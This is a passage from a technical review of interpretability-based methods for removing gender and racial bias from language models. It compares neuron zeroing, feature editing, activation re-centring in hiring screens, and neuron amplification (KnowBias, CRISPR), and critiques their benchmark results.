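| StereoSet: stereotype preferred | 65.4% | 60.6% | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| DiFair, no clue: gap between male and female words | 6.5 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| DiFair, clue: gap between male and female words | 45.6 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 26.7 |

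Stereotyped answers became less common, but the models also started to get factual gender wrong. In about half of its new factual errors, Llama gave the opposite gender. In the rest, it gave a neutral word such as "person", which is a good answer for "nurse" but a poor one for "sister", because "sister" specifies a gender.

StereoSet did not detect this damage because all its items are about stereotypes, so confusing brothers with sisters does not lower a model's score. Llama's preferred option changed from the stereotype to the anti-stereotype on three of the 104 items and from the stereotype to nonsense on two. A study that relied on StereoSet would have reported a small improvement.

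The DiFair results suggest that the edit weakened gender information in general. In Llama, the gap between male and female words shrank to about 34% of its original size both in sentences with no gender clue, where a gap indicates bias, and in sentences with one, where it indicates understanding. In Olmo, the two gaps shrank to 50% and 55%. Although the edit set neurons to zero, its effect resembled weakening a single gender signal that the models use for both stereotypes and facts.

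Controls support this reading. Zeroing 50 random neurons changed nothing. Zeroing 50 neurons that ranked high only for stereotypes changed none of Llama's preferred answers, so the neurons that did influence stereotypes also influenced facts.

The reason may be that many of these neurons work close to the output. One neuron in Olmo's last layer makes "she", "her" and "woman" less likely, and it matters for predictions based on family words, names and stereotypes. The model uses some of the same parts to predict "she" whichever of these cues it is given. Deleting these neurons can also harm grammar. On a set of prompts that called for a pronoun, deleting five neurons from Olmo reduced the total number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely next words for each prompt from 308 to 130, and increased the number of base-form verbs from 232 to 344.

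Veloso and Schütze also tried replacing the 50 neurons' values with their averages. Based on Li and Janson's measurements, this should do less harm than zeroing. It did in Llama, where the model still got 98.9% of factual answers right, compared with 89.6% after zeroing, though the preference for stereotyped answers also fell less, from 78.8% to 68.8%. In Olmo, averaging was much worse than zeroing, with factual accuracy falling to 73.1% rather than 93.4%, so it is not a safe default, at least for neurons.

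### How far the two studies conflict

Gender is the only attribute that both studies cover, and their results on it are compatible. Shan and Mueller preserved name recognition but removed very little gender bias on professions. Veloso and Schütze found the same with a smaller edit. Zeroing ten neurons in Llama reduced the preference for stereotyped answers by 1.3 points and factual accuracy by 1.1. Damage became obvious only when the edit was large enough to change many stereotyped answers. The main evidence for independence, the 34% reduction, concerns race, which GKnow does not cover.

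The choice of control also matters, and names seem to be a lenient one. In GKnow, circuits based on names recovered the least performance on other tasks. When the task was to name a gender, the circuit for names recovered 49% of Llama's performance on stereotypes, compared with 71% for the circuit for factual nouns. A model may therefore process names through partly separate connections, and an edit could leave those intact while damaging how the model handles words like "sister". The education scores also suggest that names are a lenient control, since edits that passed the names test still damaged the model's knowledge of professions.

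Features may still separate bias from knowledge about groups better than neurons do. Sparse autoencoders are meant to split a model's activations into single concepts, while a neuron often takes part in several. The Winogender results are consistent with such an advantage, but they can't confirm it because the two studies used different models. A direct test would zero neurons and features in the same model, adjust both edits until they reduce stereotyped answers equally, and compare the loss on GKnow's factual prompts. Until someone does this, the question is open for race, but for gender the evidence for entanglement is stronger, because it comes from larger edits and a control closer to what the edit might damage.

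### Damage to grammar and entity recognition

An edit can also damage knowledge unrelated to groups. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) edited connections in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, using prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for nationality and "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" for gender. They replaced the values of the connections that mattered most to the biased continuation with values from a prompt about a more neutral term, such as "Emirati" or "broadcaster". Unlike zeroing, this gives later layers values that the model produces itself, although for a different sentence.

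They then tested grammar with CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, and entity recognition with CoNLL-2003, where the task is to find the names of people, places and organisations. The table shows the percentage change in each score, with two sentence patterns for each kind of bias.

| Model | Bias edited | Bias | Grammar | Entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
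| GPT-2 Small | Nationality, pattern 1 | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | Gender, pattern 1 | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | Nationality, pattern 1 | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | Nationality, pattern 2 | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | Gender, pattern 2 | −1.2% | −10.0% | −1.2% |
| Llama-2 | Nationality, pattern 2 | −35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2 | Gender, pattern 1 | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

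Chandna and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between reducing bias and preserving other abilities. In their results, most edits weakened other abilities, but the loss was not consistently proportional to the reduction in bias. In Llama-2, one edit reduced nationality bias by a third with no measurable loss, while in GPT-2 Large, a gender edit lowered the grammar score by a tenth and barely reduced bias. These extremes would be hard to explain if reducing bias always weakened other abilities. They might instead reflect how well the method found the relevant connections in each case.

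Some of the apparent reductions in bias could also come from damage to the model. For most of their analysis, Chandna and colleagues measured bias by adding up the probabilities of positive words (or male words, for gender) among the model's ten most likely next words. Damage that spreads probability over more words lowers that total, even if the model treats every nationality as it did before. They did not compare their results with the effect of removing random connections.

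Which connections were important also depended heavily on wording. For nationality, adding "As expected," to the start of the sentence changed most of the important connections. For gender, the important connections overlapped substantially across patterns, which agrees with GKnow's evidence that models have general-purpose mechanisms for gender.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

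Separating stereotypes from knowledge is easier when a model has only one job and that job never requires gender. This is the setting for SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person decides which features to remove:

1. Find the sparse-autoencoder features that most affect a classifier's answers.
2. Read examples of text on which each feature is active, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
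3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

The SHIFT experiment used biographies from Bias in Bios. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could do equally well by learning either occupation or gender. The test set had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The "worst group" in the table is the combination of gender and occupation that the classifier labels least accurately.

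| Classifier built on Pythia-70M | Occupation accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features zeroed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Before the edit, the classifier relied mostly on gender. SHIFT removed 55 of 67 features, which almost eliminated the classifier's use of gender, and retraining on the same one-sided data didn't restore that use. After LEACE, by contrast, refitting the occupation classifier restored much of the gap between women and men. On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT alone raised occupation accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, but retraining afterward raised it to 95.0%.

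However, a method can pass this test by ignoring only a few words. Ten of the 55 features come from the embedding layer, which represents each word or piece of a word without its context. Zeroing only those ten gives an occupation accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the result of zeroing all 55. Zeroing only the other 45 gives 84% and 58.5%. Even without an autoencoder, a classifier trained on the same biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" removed reaches 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group.

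So the experiment shows that zeroing features can keep a classifier from using gender, but not that SHIFT achieves more than deleting gendered words would. SHIFT might still have an advantage where deleting words isn't an option, for example when nobody knows in advance that the training data contain a misleading pattern, and so nobody can list the words to delete. A person reading the features could notice the pattern. Testing this would require a misleading pattern that a short list of words can't identify.

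## Neutralising race and gender in hiring and other decisions

Like SHIFT's occupation classifier, a language model that screens job applicants has a single task, and neither race nor gender should affect the result. It is therefore acceptable for an edit to remove some of the model's information about demographic groups. The harder problem is that every employer writes its own instructions, so the edit has to work on prompts its designers never saw. Karvonen and Marks report the most encouraging results on this problem so far.

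### How realistic details bring out a gap

The study used 111 résumés from information technology workers. Every prompt included one of the four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. With little other context, the four open models tested had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. When the prompt also included Meta's name, job locations and text from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

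Small changes to the prompt had large effects. The gap in the commercial models disappeared when they had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The maximum gap of 12 points is an average over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

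The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet or the other commercial models. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Tamika Williams "despite some format issues" but rejected the same résumé from Todd Baker, partly because of its outdated format.

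The contrast between simple and realistic prompts may exaggerate how well the instructions worked in the simple ones. Mistral recommended an interview for 86.9% of candidates in the simple setting and 39.7% in the realistic one. When a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cut-off for a slight preference to change the decision, so Mistral may have had the preference in the simple setting too.

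Other models and countries show different patterns. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models did so significantly, and several favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women on Japanese résumés, despite being told to ignore names and gender. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that men with Chinese or Caucasian associations got better results than women with Malay or Indian ones in a Singapore test set.

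An employer may therefore not know in advance which group a model will favour. Re-centring doesn't require that knowledge, because it moves both groups to the same value.

### Moving both groups to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks find the directions for race and gender with short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, which a language model wrote for an earlier study by Tamkin and colleagues. The edit has four steps:

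1. For each group, average the model's activations over all word positions, separately at every layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation across activations, and rescale the whole list to length one. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along u.
4. When the model reads a résumé, re-centre each activation on that midpoint, at every layer and word position, for race and gender together.

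Repeating the edit at every layer helps if the model infers race again from the rest of the résumé, because the edit at the next layer resets the value along that layer's direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons, and it reduced the loss of knowledge in the Gemma-3 models. But it can also leave a difference between the group averages after the edit. Suppose the averages differ by (3, 1), and the two numbers have standard deviations of 3 and 1. The scaled difference is (1, 1), so u points equally along both numbers. Removing the difference along u subtracts (2, 2) from (3, 1), which leaves (1, −1). Everyone now has the same value along u, but the group averages still differ, so by the theorem behind LEACE a linear classifier can still predict the group better than guessing. Without the scaling, editing a single direction would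 make the group averages match exactly.

Even a linear classifier may therefore still be able to detect race or gender after the edit. The evidence that the edit works comes from the model's decisions.

### Re-centring or zeroing

Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3 broke down in their preliminary test of zeroing because its unusually large activations make it more sensitive to such edits. They give no numbers for this test, so it shows only that zeroing can fail badly where re-centring works, not how often that happens or whether re-centring would have done less damage in Gemma-2 and Mistral, which tolerated zeroing.

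Marshall and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure when they edited a different behaviour. In a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle, zeroing a direction produced random characters, while re-centring produced coherent text. They also tried more sophisticated erasure methods such as LEACE, but these gave no better control over the behaviour, and often worse control.

Nguyen and Tan provide the best numerical comparison. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, profiles of invented university and job applicants, each with a name and a few qualifications, such as grades or years of experience. To find the part of the activation that represents race, they trained a subspace with a swapping test. They replaced one applicant's values in the subspace with another's and checked whether the decision became what it would have been with the other applicant's name. In Gemma, it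 did up to 85% of the time.

They then compared their averaging edit, which is a form of re-centring, with setting the values in the subspace to zero. For each profile, they coded the four decisions, one per race, as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and took the standard deviation. The bias score is this standard deviation multiplied by 100 and averaged over the profiles. Each cell below gives the bias score, then the average acceptance rate.

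| Model and task | No edit | Re-centring | Zeroing | Zeroing a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 / 55.4% | 5.75 / 60.4% | 2.60 / 62.9% | 0.00 / 0.0% |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 / 64.4% | 5.31 / 66.7% | 0.00 / 0.0% | 0.00 / 0.0% |
| Llama, admissions | 14.20 / 52.3% | 9.58 / 53.4% | 9.48 / 39.6% | 1.10 / 0.8% |
| Llama, hiring | 26.79 / 69.4% | 37.84 / 56.9% | 0.00 / 0.0% | 0.00 / 0.1% |

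A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs from the rest, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's original admissions score of 13.54 therefore means the decision depended on race for 27 to 31% of profiles. Re-centring lowered that to 12 or 13%.

Zeroing made both models reject every job applicant, which gives a perfect bias score. Zeroing a random subspace of the same size also made Gemma reject everyone, so losing the information about race was probably not the cause. The subspace had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so zeroing it removed about a quarter of an activation, a far larger change than Karvonen and Marks made with one direction per attribute.

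When zeroing didn't break the model, it reduced bias at least as much as re-centring did. Gemma's bias score in admissions decisions fell further with zeroing, and the acceptance rate remained plausible. Re-centring also failed once, in Llama's hiring decisions, where it raised the acceptance rate for white applicants from 50% to 84.5% and cut the rate for Asian applicants from 83% to 19.75%. This reversed the bias and made it larger.

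Re-centring is the better edit to try first, since zeroing has broken models in all three studies, but it still needs testing on the particular model and task before use. Nguyen and Tan didn't try re-centring a random subspace, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depended on finding the right subspace.

### Interview rates and knowledge after the edit

On the four open models, Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 points in all cases and less than 1 point in most. They couldn't edit the commercial models, because editing requires access to a model's internal values. The table shows the side effects as pairs of values, before and after the edit.

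| Model | MMLU | Interview rate, simple prompts | Interview rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% → 79.82% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% → 75.19% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% → 76.18% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% → 69.48% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Mistral's MMLU score fell by 0.10 points, while Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.71, or about 8% of its margin above random guessing. With simple prompts, which showed little bias to begin with, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

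Average interview rates moved more with realistic prompts, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate. If two equally large groups are 12 points apart, each is 6 points from the average, so bringing both to a rate somewhere in between can move the average by at most 6 points. Even if a racial gap and a gender gap of 12 points each added together, the limit would be 12. Besides narrowing the gaps, the edit must also have made the model more willing to interview people in general.

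### The kind of fairness that the test measures

Each group in the experiment has the same résumés, so equal interview rates satisfy demographic parity on this test set. The design also resembles a test of counterfactual fairness, since it changes only the signals of a person's group. But counterfactual fairness applies to each individual's decision, and changes in individual decisions can cancel out when only group rates are compared.

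In the data from Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applications in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. The net gap was 3.01 points, so about 2,183 of these decisions favoured the Black-associated name and 1,460 the white-associated one. If the two numbers had been equal, the gap would have been zero, but the name would still have decided the outcome for thousands of applicants. A gap below 1 point after re-centring therefore doesn't show that few individual decisions depend on race. Nguyen and Tan's bias score would detect such differences because it compares the decisions on each profile before averaging.

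The experiment doesn't test equalised odds, because that would require knowing which candidates deserved an interview. A model could favour one group among strong candidates and the other among weak ones, and still have equal overall rates. Without knowing who deserved an interview, we also can't tell whether the edited model still picks good candidates. Real applicants also differ in more than their names, so equal rates on matched résumés don't imply equal rates in an actual pool.

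Karvonen and Marks aim to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to erase everything the model associates with them. But they make the edit at every word position, and if this removed factual knowledge about gender, MMLU scores would hardly change. A general assistant would need that knowledge, though a model used only for screening may not.

### From names to colleges and other prompts

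Deleting names from résumés doesn't hide race or gender, because models can infer them from other details. *Small Changes, Big Impact* reports that 18 models inferred ethnicity from the languages an applicant speaks, and gender from hobbies and activities. Karvonen and Marks tested a similar clue by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal white ones.

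The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit removed most of this gap too, although its race directions came from a different dataset with more explicit signals of race. This suggests that race was a large part of the cause, though the colleges' prestige and location may also have contributed.

This is better transfer than Nguyen and Tan achieved with their subspace, which failed when a bulleted list replaced running text, though a subspace learned from lists did reduce bias in running text, from 10.94 to 6.44. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, re-centring lowered the score from 22.32 to 4.83. But replacing the entire activation with an average lowered it to 5.05, so that result is weak evidence about the subspace.

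Several differences between the studies could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred and Nguyen and Tan's often didn't. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer, at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. They also trained the subspace to change decisions in one format, so it may have captured details of how the model decides in that format. Karvonen and Marks averaged over every position and edited every layer, and their models were four to thirteen times larger. Trying both edits on one model would show which of these differences matters.

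### Race in clinical notes

Edits to single features have transferred poorly from simple tasks to realistic ones. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B that predict whether a hospital patient is Black or white. The most predictive feature in each model was active on the words "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds. Only 4.3% of the patient notes stated the patient's race.

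They first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, 500 for each. The table shows the percentage who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Race feature zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Zeroing a single feature did better on all three than an instruction did. Ahsan and Wallace then gave the models summaries of real hospital stays, inserted the patient's race, and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. For a fourth task, they asked whether to prescribe pain medication in cases where the right answer was always "yes". They measured the log-odds of "yes" over "no". For uterine fibroids, the log-odds were 0.51 higher when the patient was Black, so the odds were about 67%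 higher for the same notes.

This time they zeroed seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The log-odds changed by only 0.01 to 2.9%. The racial difference shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and didn't change in the other three comparisons. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five comparisons, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse. Zeroing features in five layers at once didn't help.

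Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more widely dispersed in realistic tasks and mixed with medical concepts. If so, part of the failure could be because they kept only features with descriptions related to race or ethnicity. A difference of group averages includes every linear difference between the groups, whatever its apparent subject, so re-centring along that direction might remove more of the gap from these notes.

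An edit that removes a racial signal might also remove medical information that a doctor needs. Ahsan and Wallace explicitly reject demographic parity as a goal in medicine, because relevant clinical facts can be associated with race. This makes medicine a harder setting than hiring, where an edit can treat a racial signal and a fact correlated with it alike only if that fact doesn't matter for the job.

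### Racial signals behind equal decisions

A model can treat groups equally and still represent them differently inside. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same income, credit score and loan, but with a white-associated name in one and a Black-associated name in the other. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name.

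Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the network, from almost nothing to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, before falling to about 8 in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applications with white-associated names. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for applications with Black-associated names toward the white average had much less effect. Qwen2.5-14B also made equal decisions, but in that model the shift had the most effect on applications with Black-associated names. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit made the answers incoherent.

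These pushes are far outside the normal range. Adding the difference once would turn the average white-associated application into the average Black-associated one, and Tripathy and Buckmann added it up to 40 times. Since the difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, the largest push is about 40% of that size. Pushes this large could make a model deny loans by damaging it generally, although the weak effect of the opposite push counts against that explanation.

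Two of the supporting tests have a similar problem, because the vectors they compare differ in length. The difference vector from a late layer was more effective in layer 24 than layer 24's own, but it was also longer, so the same multiple of it makes a larger change. Differences between names of the same race had little effect, but those vectors were much shorter. Matching the vectors' lengths would make both tests more convincing.

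The experiment does show that a model can make equal decisions on one prompt and still be able to discriminate. Tripathy and Buckmann also produced large gaps by rewording the instructions, without ever telling the model to consider race, and by retraining it a very small amount. This fits the hiring results, where adding a company description was enough to produce a gap. Karvonen and Marks looked for warning signs inside models that seemed fair in simple tests. Models appeared to develop larger gaps later if more of the features that most affected their decisions were related to race and gender, but there were too few models to be confident.

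Re-centring should give some protection against such a signal. If someone pushes an activation along the edited direction, the edit moves it back to the midpoint. The part of the push in other directions would survive, and because of the scaling in step 2, the edited direction doesn't exactly match the difference between the groups. Karvonen and Marks used Gemma-3 12B, as did Tripathy and Buckmann, so repeating the mortgage experiment on a re-centred copy would show how much of the signal remains usable.

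## Strengthening components and adding steering vectors

Most of the edits described so far delete, weaken or overwrite parts of the model. Pan and colleagues' method, KnowBias, instead strengthens neurons that help a model recognise bias. A model may write a stereotyped sentence yet, when asked, answer that the stereotype is unfair. Pan and colleagues reason that giving this knowledge more influence should reduce stereotyping, because psychologists have linked people's awareness of bias to less biased judgements.

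### Finding neurons that recognise bias

KnowBias starts with 45 yes-or-no questions, 15 each about gender, race and religion. They cover five traits, such as problem-solving, and none mentions a specific group. One type asks whether the attribute affects the trait, as in "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", and the expected answer is "no". The other two types ask in different words whether it is biased to believe that one race, gender or religion is better at something, and the expected answer is "yes". The method then has four steps:

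1. Score every neuron on every question by how much it raises the probability of the expected answer.
2. For each attribute, keep the neurons that reach at least 10% of the highest score in the model on at least 10% of the questions. With 15 questions, that means at least two.
3. Combine the lists for gender, race and religion.
4. Whenever the model runs, multiply the value h of each listed neuron by a factor λ, written h ← λh.

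The score in step 1 uses integrated gradients:

score = h × ∫₀¹ (slope of P(expected answer) when the neuron's value is γh) dγ

Shan and Mueller scored features in much the same way. For a single neuron, the score is the probability of the expected answer with the neuron intact minus the probability with the neuron set to zero, so it measures the effect of deleting the neuron. Using this score to choose neurons to amplify assumes that raising a neuron above its normal value moves the probability in the same direction as raising it from zero to normal.

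KnowBias amplified 384 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, 723 in Qwen-3-4B and 138 in Llama-3.1-8B, at most 0.21% of each model's neurons. The amplification factor λ was 2 for the Llama models and 3.5 for Qwen. For Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron had to pass the threshold on only 5% of the questions to be selected, so one question was enough.

### KnowBias and CRISPR

*Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CRISPR, a method for deleting "bias neurons". It requires multiple-choice questions with known answers and treats the most probable wrong answer as the biased one. A neuron's score is its contribution to that wrong answer minus its contribution to the right one. Each contribution is the neuron's value times the gradient of the answer's probability. CRISPR then deletes the neurons with the highest scores.

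On Flan-T5-large, a Google model with 780 million parameters, CRISPR raised accuracy on BBQ's questions about socioeconomic status from 66.7% to 85.1% by deleting 30 neurons. On a smaller version of the model, deleting as many random neurons as CRISPR did had no effect. But nothing in the score refers to demographic groups. CRISPR also raised the smaller model's accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, from 61.0% to 73.3%, by deleting four neurons. It seems to find neurons that favour wrong answers, whether or not those answers are biased.

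Pan and colleagues compared KnowBias with CRISPR and six other methods. The table averages their results over gender, race and religion. BBQ bias is the size of the bias score on ambiguous questions, from 0 (ideal) to 100. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four sets of science and common-sense questions.

| Model | Measure | Ideal | No edit | CRISPR | KnowBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
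| Llama-3.2-3B | BBQ bias, ambiguous | 0 | 3.17 | 2.90 | 1.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 77.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | StereoSet ICAT | 100 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reasoning | 100 | 58.5 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | BBQ bias, ambiguous | 0 | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.20 |
| Qwen-3-4B | CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | StereoSet ICAT | 100 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
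| Qwen-3-4B | Reasoning | 100 | 87.0 | 82.0 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BBQ bias, ambiguous | 0 | 3.54 | 2.82 | 1.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 58.5 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StereoSet ICAT | 100 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 100 | 66.6 | 62.2 | 63.7 |

KnowBias did better than CRISPR on every bias measure except CrowS-Pairs on Llama-3.1-8B. It also had the best average rank of the eight methods on all three models. But it lowered the reasoning score by 2.5 points on Qwen and 2.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B. CRISPR uses a separate edit for each attribute, and its gender edit lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 1.1 points.

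### Is strengthening better than removal?

Pan and colleagues argue that neurons linked to biased answers often serve other functions too, so deleting them harms the model, while strengthening knowledge of bias avoids this. The comparison with CRISPR can't establish this because the two methods edit different neurons and use different questions and scoring formulas. On Qwen, CRISPR barely changed the bias scores but still lowered the reasoning score by five points, so it probably deleted the wrong neurons for that model. Outperforming CRISPR on Qwen is therefore weak evidence against removal in general.

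A fair test would apply both operations to both sets of neurons:

| Neurons | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Those that help recognise bias | Not tested | KnowBias |
| Those that favour biased answers | CRISPR | Not tested |

With λ = 2, the two edits are also the same size, since doubling a neuron adds its value h and zeroing it subtracts h. If Pan and colleagues are right, zeroing the neurons in the first row should make the model more biased, and so should doubling those in the second row. If zeroing the first row also improved the scores, the improvement would probably come from disrupting the model.

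The study compares amplifying the chosen neurons in Llama-3.2-3B with amplifying 384 random ones. On StereoSet's two-sentence items, the average ICAT rose from 68.9 to 71.5 with random neurons and to 79.6 with the chosen ones. On CrowS-Pairs, random neurons made the average score slightly worse. The choice of neurons therefore matters, although amplifying the same number of neurons does not necessarily disturb the model equally. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that editing two "general neurons" can erase a model's capabilities.

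There is some reason to think amplification could work where deletion fails. When Martra and colleagues zeroed a single high-scoring neuron, average BBQ bias changed by about a tenth of a percentage point, and five of nine generated texts stayed identical. They suggest that other neurons compensated. Doubling a neuron might have a larger effect than deleting it if the rest of the network compensates well for a missing neuron but poorly for an amplified one, though they did not test this.

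The chosen neurons also may not encode knowledge of bias. Two thirds of the questions have the answer "yes", so a neuron that favours "yes" on any subject could pass the thresholds. That can't be the whole explanation, because neurons chosen only with the "no" questions raised the same ICAT average to 76.1. But both sets might contain neurons that help with yes-or-no questions in general. Amplifying neurons chosen with questions about another subject, such as geography, would show how much of the increase depends on the subject.

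The edit carries over between attributes. Editing neurons chosen with questions about race raised the StereoSet gender score from 70.0 to 85.5, slightly more than the 84.0 reached by editing neurons chosen with questions about gender. General knowledge about bias in these neurons would explain this, but so would any broad change in how the model answers.

### Less bias or more "unknown" answers

BBQ's standard score for ambiguous questions has two parts:

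bias = (1 − share of "unknown" answers) × lean

The lean is twice the share of stereotyped answers among answers other than "unknown", minus one. If a model answers "unknown" 60% of the time and picks the stereotype in 54% of its other answers, its lean is 0.08 and its bias score is 0.032. If an edit raises the share of "unknown" answers to 80% without changing the lean, the score falls to 0.016. In the table, the score for Llama-3.2-3B falls by almost exactly this amount.

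Answering "unknown" more often is an improvement on these questions, but not on clear ones, where the text gives the answer. Pan and colleagues report neither accuracy nor the share of "unknown" answers, so their results can't distinguish a fairer model from one that avoids answering.

Their scores on the clear questions don't settle the matter. The unedited models score between −0.69 and −0.95, but a model that answers every question correctly should score about 0. Under the standard formula, −0.95 means that over 97% of the answers that name someone go against the stereotype, even though the text supports the stereotype in about half the questions. That is implausible for a competent model, and the paper doesn't explain it.

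Other results suggest that refusals aren't the full explanation. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare the probabilities of fixed sentences, so a model can't improve its score by refusing. On a benchmark adapted from BBQ, KnowBias also raised both of Llama-3.2-3B's difference-awareness scores, DiffAware from 24.1% to 32.7% and CtxtAware from 23.2% to 47.4%. Refusing to single out any group would have lowered DiffAware, although 32.7% is only about what guessing would give.

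The StereoSet gains may not mean that the model became fairer. In one example about an Eritrean man, the edit lowered the probability of a sentence about him taking food to a homeless shelter from 84% to 50%, and raised that of "He was looking for a car to steal" from 11% to 50%. This even split improves the StereoSet score, but few people would call the edited model fairer to Eritreans. The probability of a meaningless third sentence fell from 4% to below 1%, so the edit had not simply made the model worse at telling sensible sentences from meaningless ones.

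CRISPR's results need the same check. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, so a model that always responds "can't answer" scores 50%. Flan-T5-large scored 85.1%, so it must have answered at least 70% of the clear questions correctly, even if it got every ambiguous one right. On questions about age, however, the smallest Flan-T5 rose from 43.6% to 60.3%, which it could have reached by getting every ambiguous question right and only 21% of the clear ones. Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two halves.

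### Sharpening or flattening attention

An older form of reweighting has only one number to set and doesn't choose components at all. An attention head calculates its weights by scoring each word and then converting the scores. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, multiply the scores by a factor β before this conversion:

attention = softmax(β QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ contains the scores, d is the length of the vectors used to compute them, and V holds the information to be mixed. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% with β = 1. With β = 0.5, the weights become 51%, 31% and 19%, and with β = 4 the first word gets 98%. With β = 0, all words get equal weight.

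An earlier method had trained models to spread their attention widely, to keep them from relying on a few stereotyped words. Zayed and colleagues argued that spreading attention helps if the model concentrates on "she", but can also bring in a stereotype that the model had been ignoring. They tested the idea on classifiers that detect sexist or toxic text, built on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. For each classifier, they chose the β between 0 and 10 that most improved demographic parity without a drop of more than 3% in how well the classifier ranked texts. They measured parity by swapping the gender words in simple template sentences.

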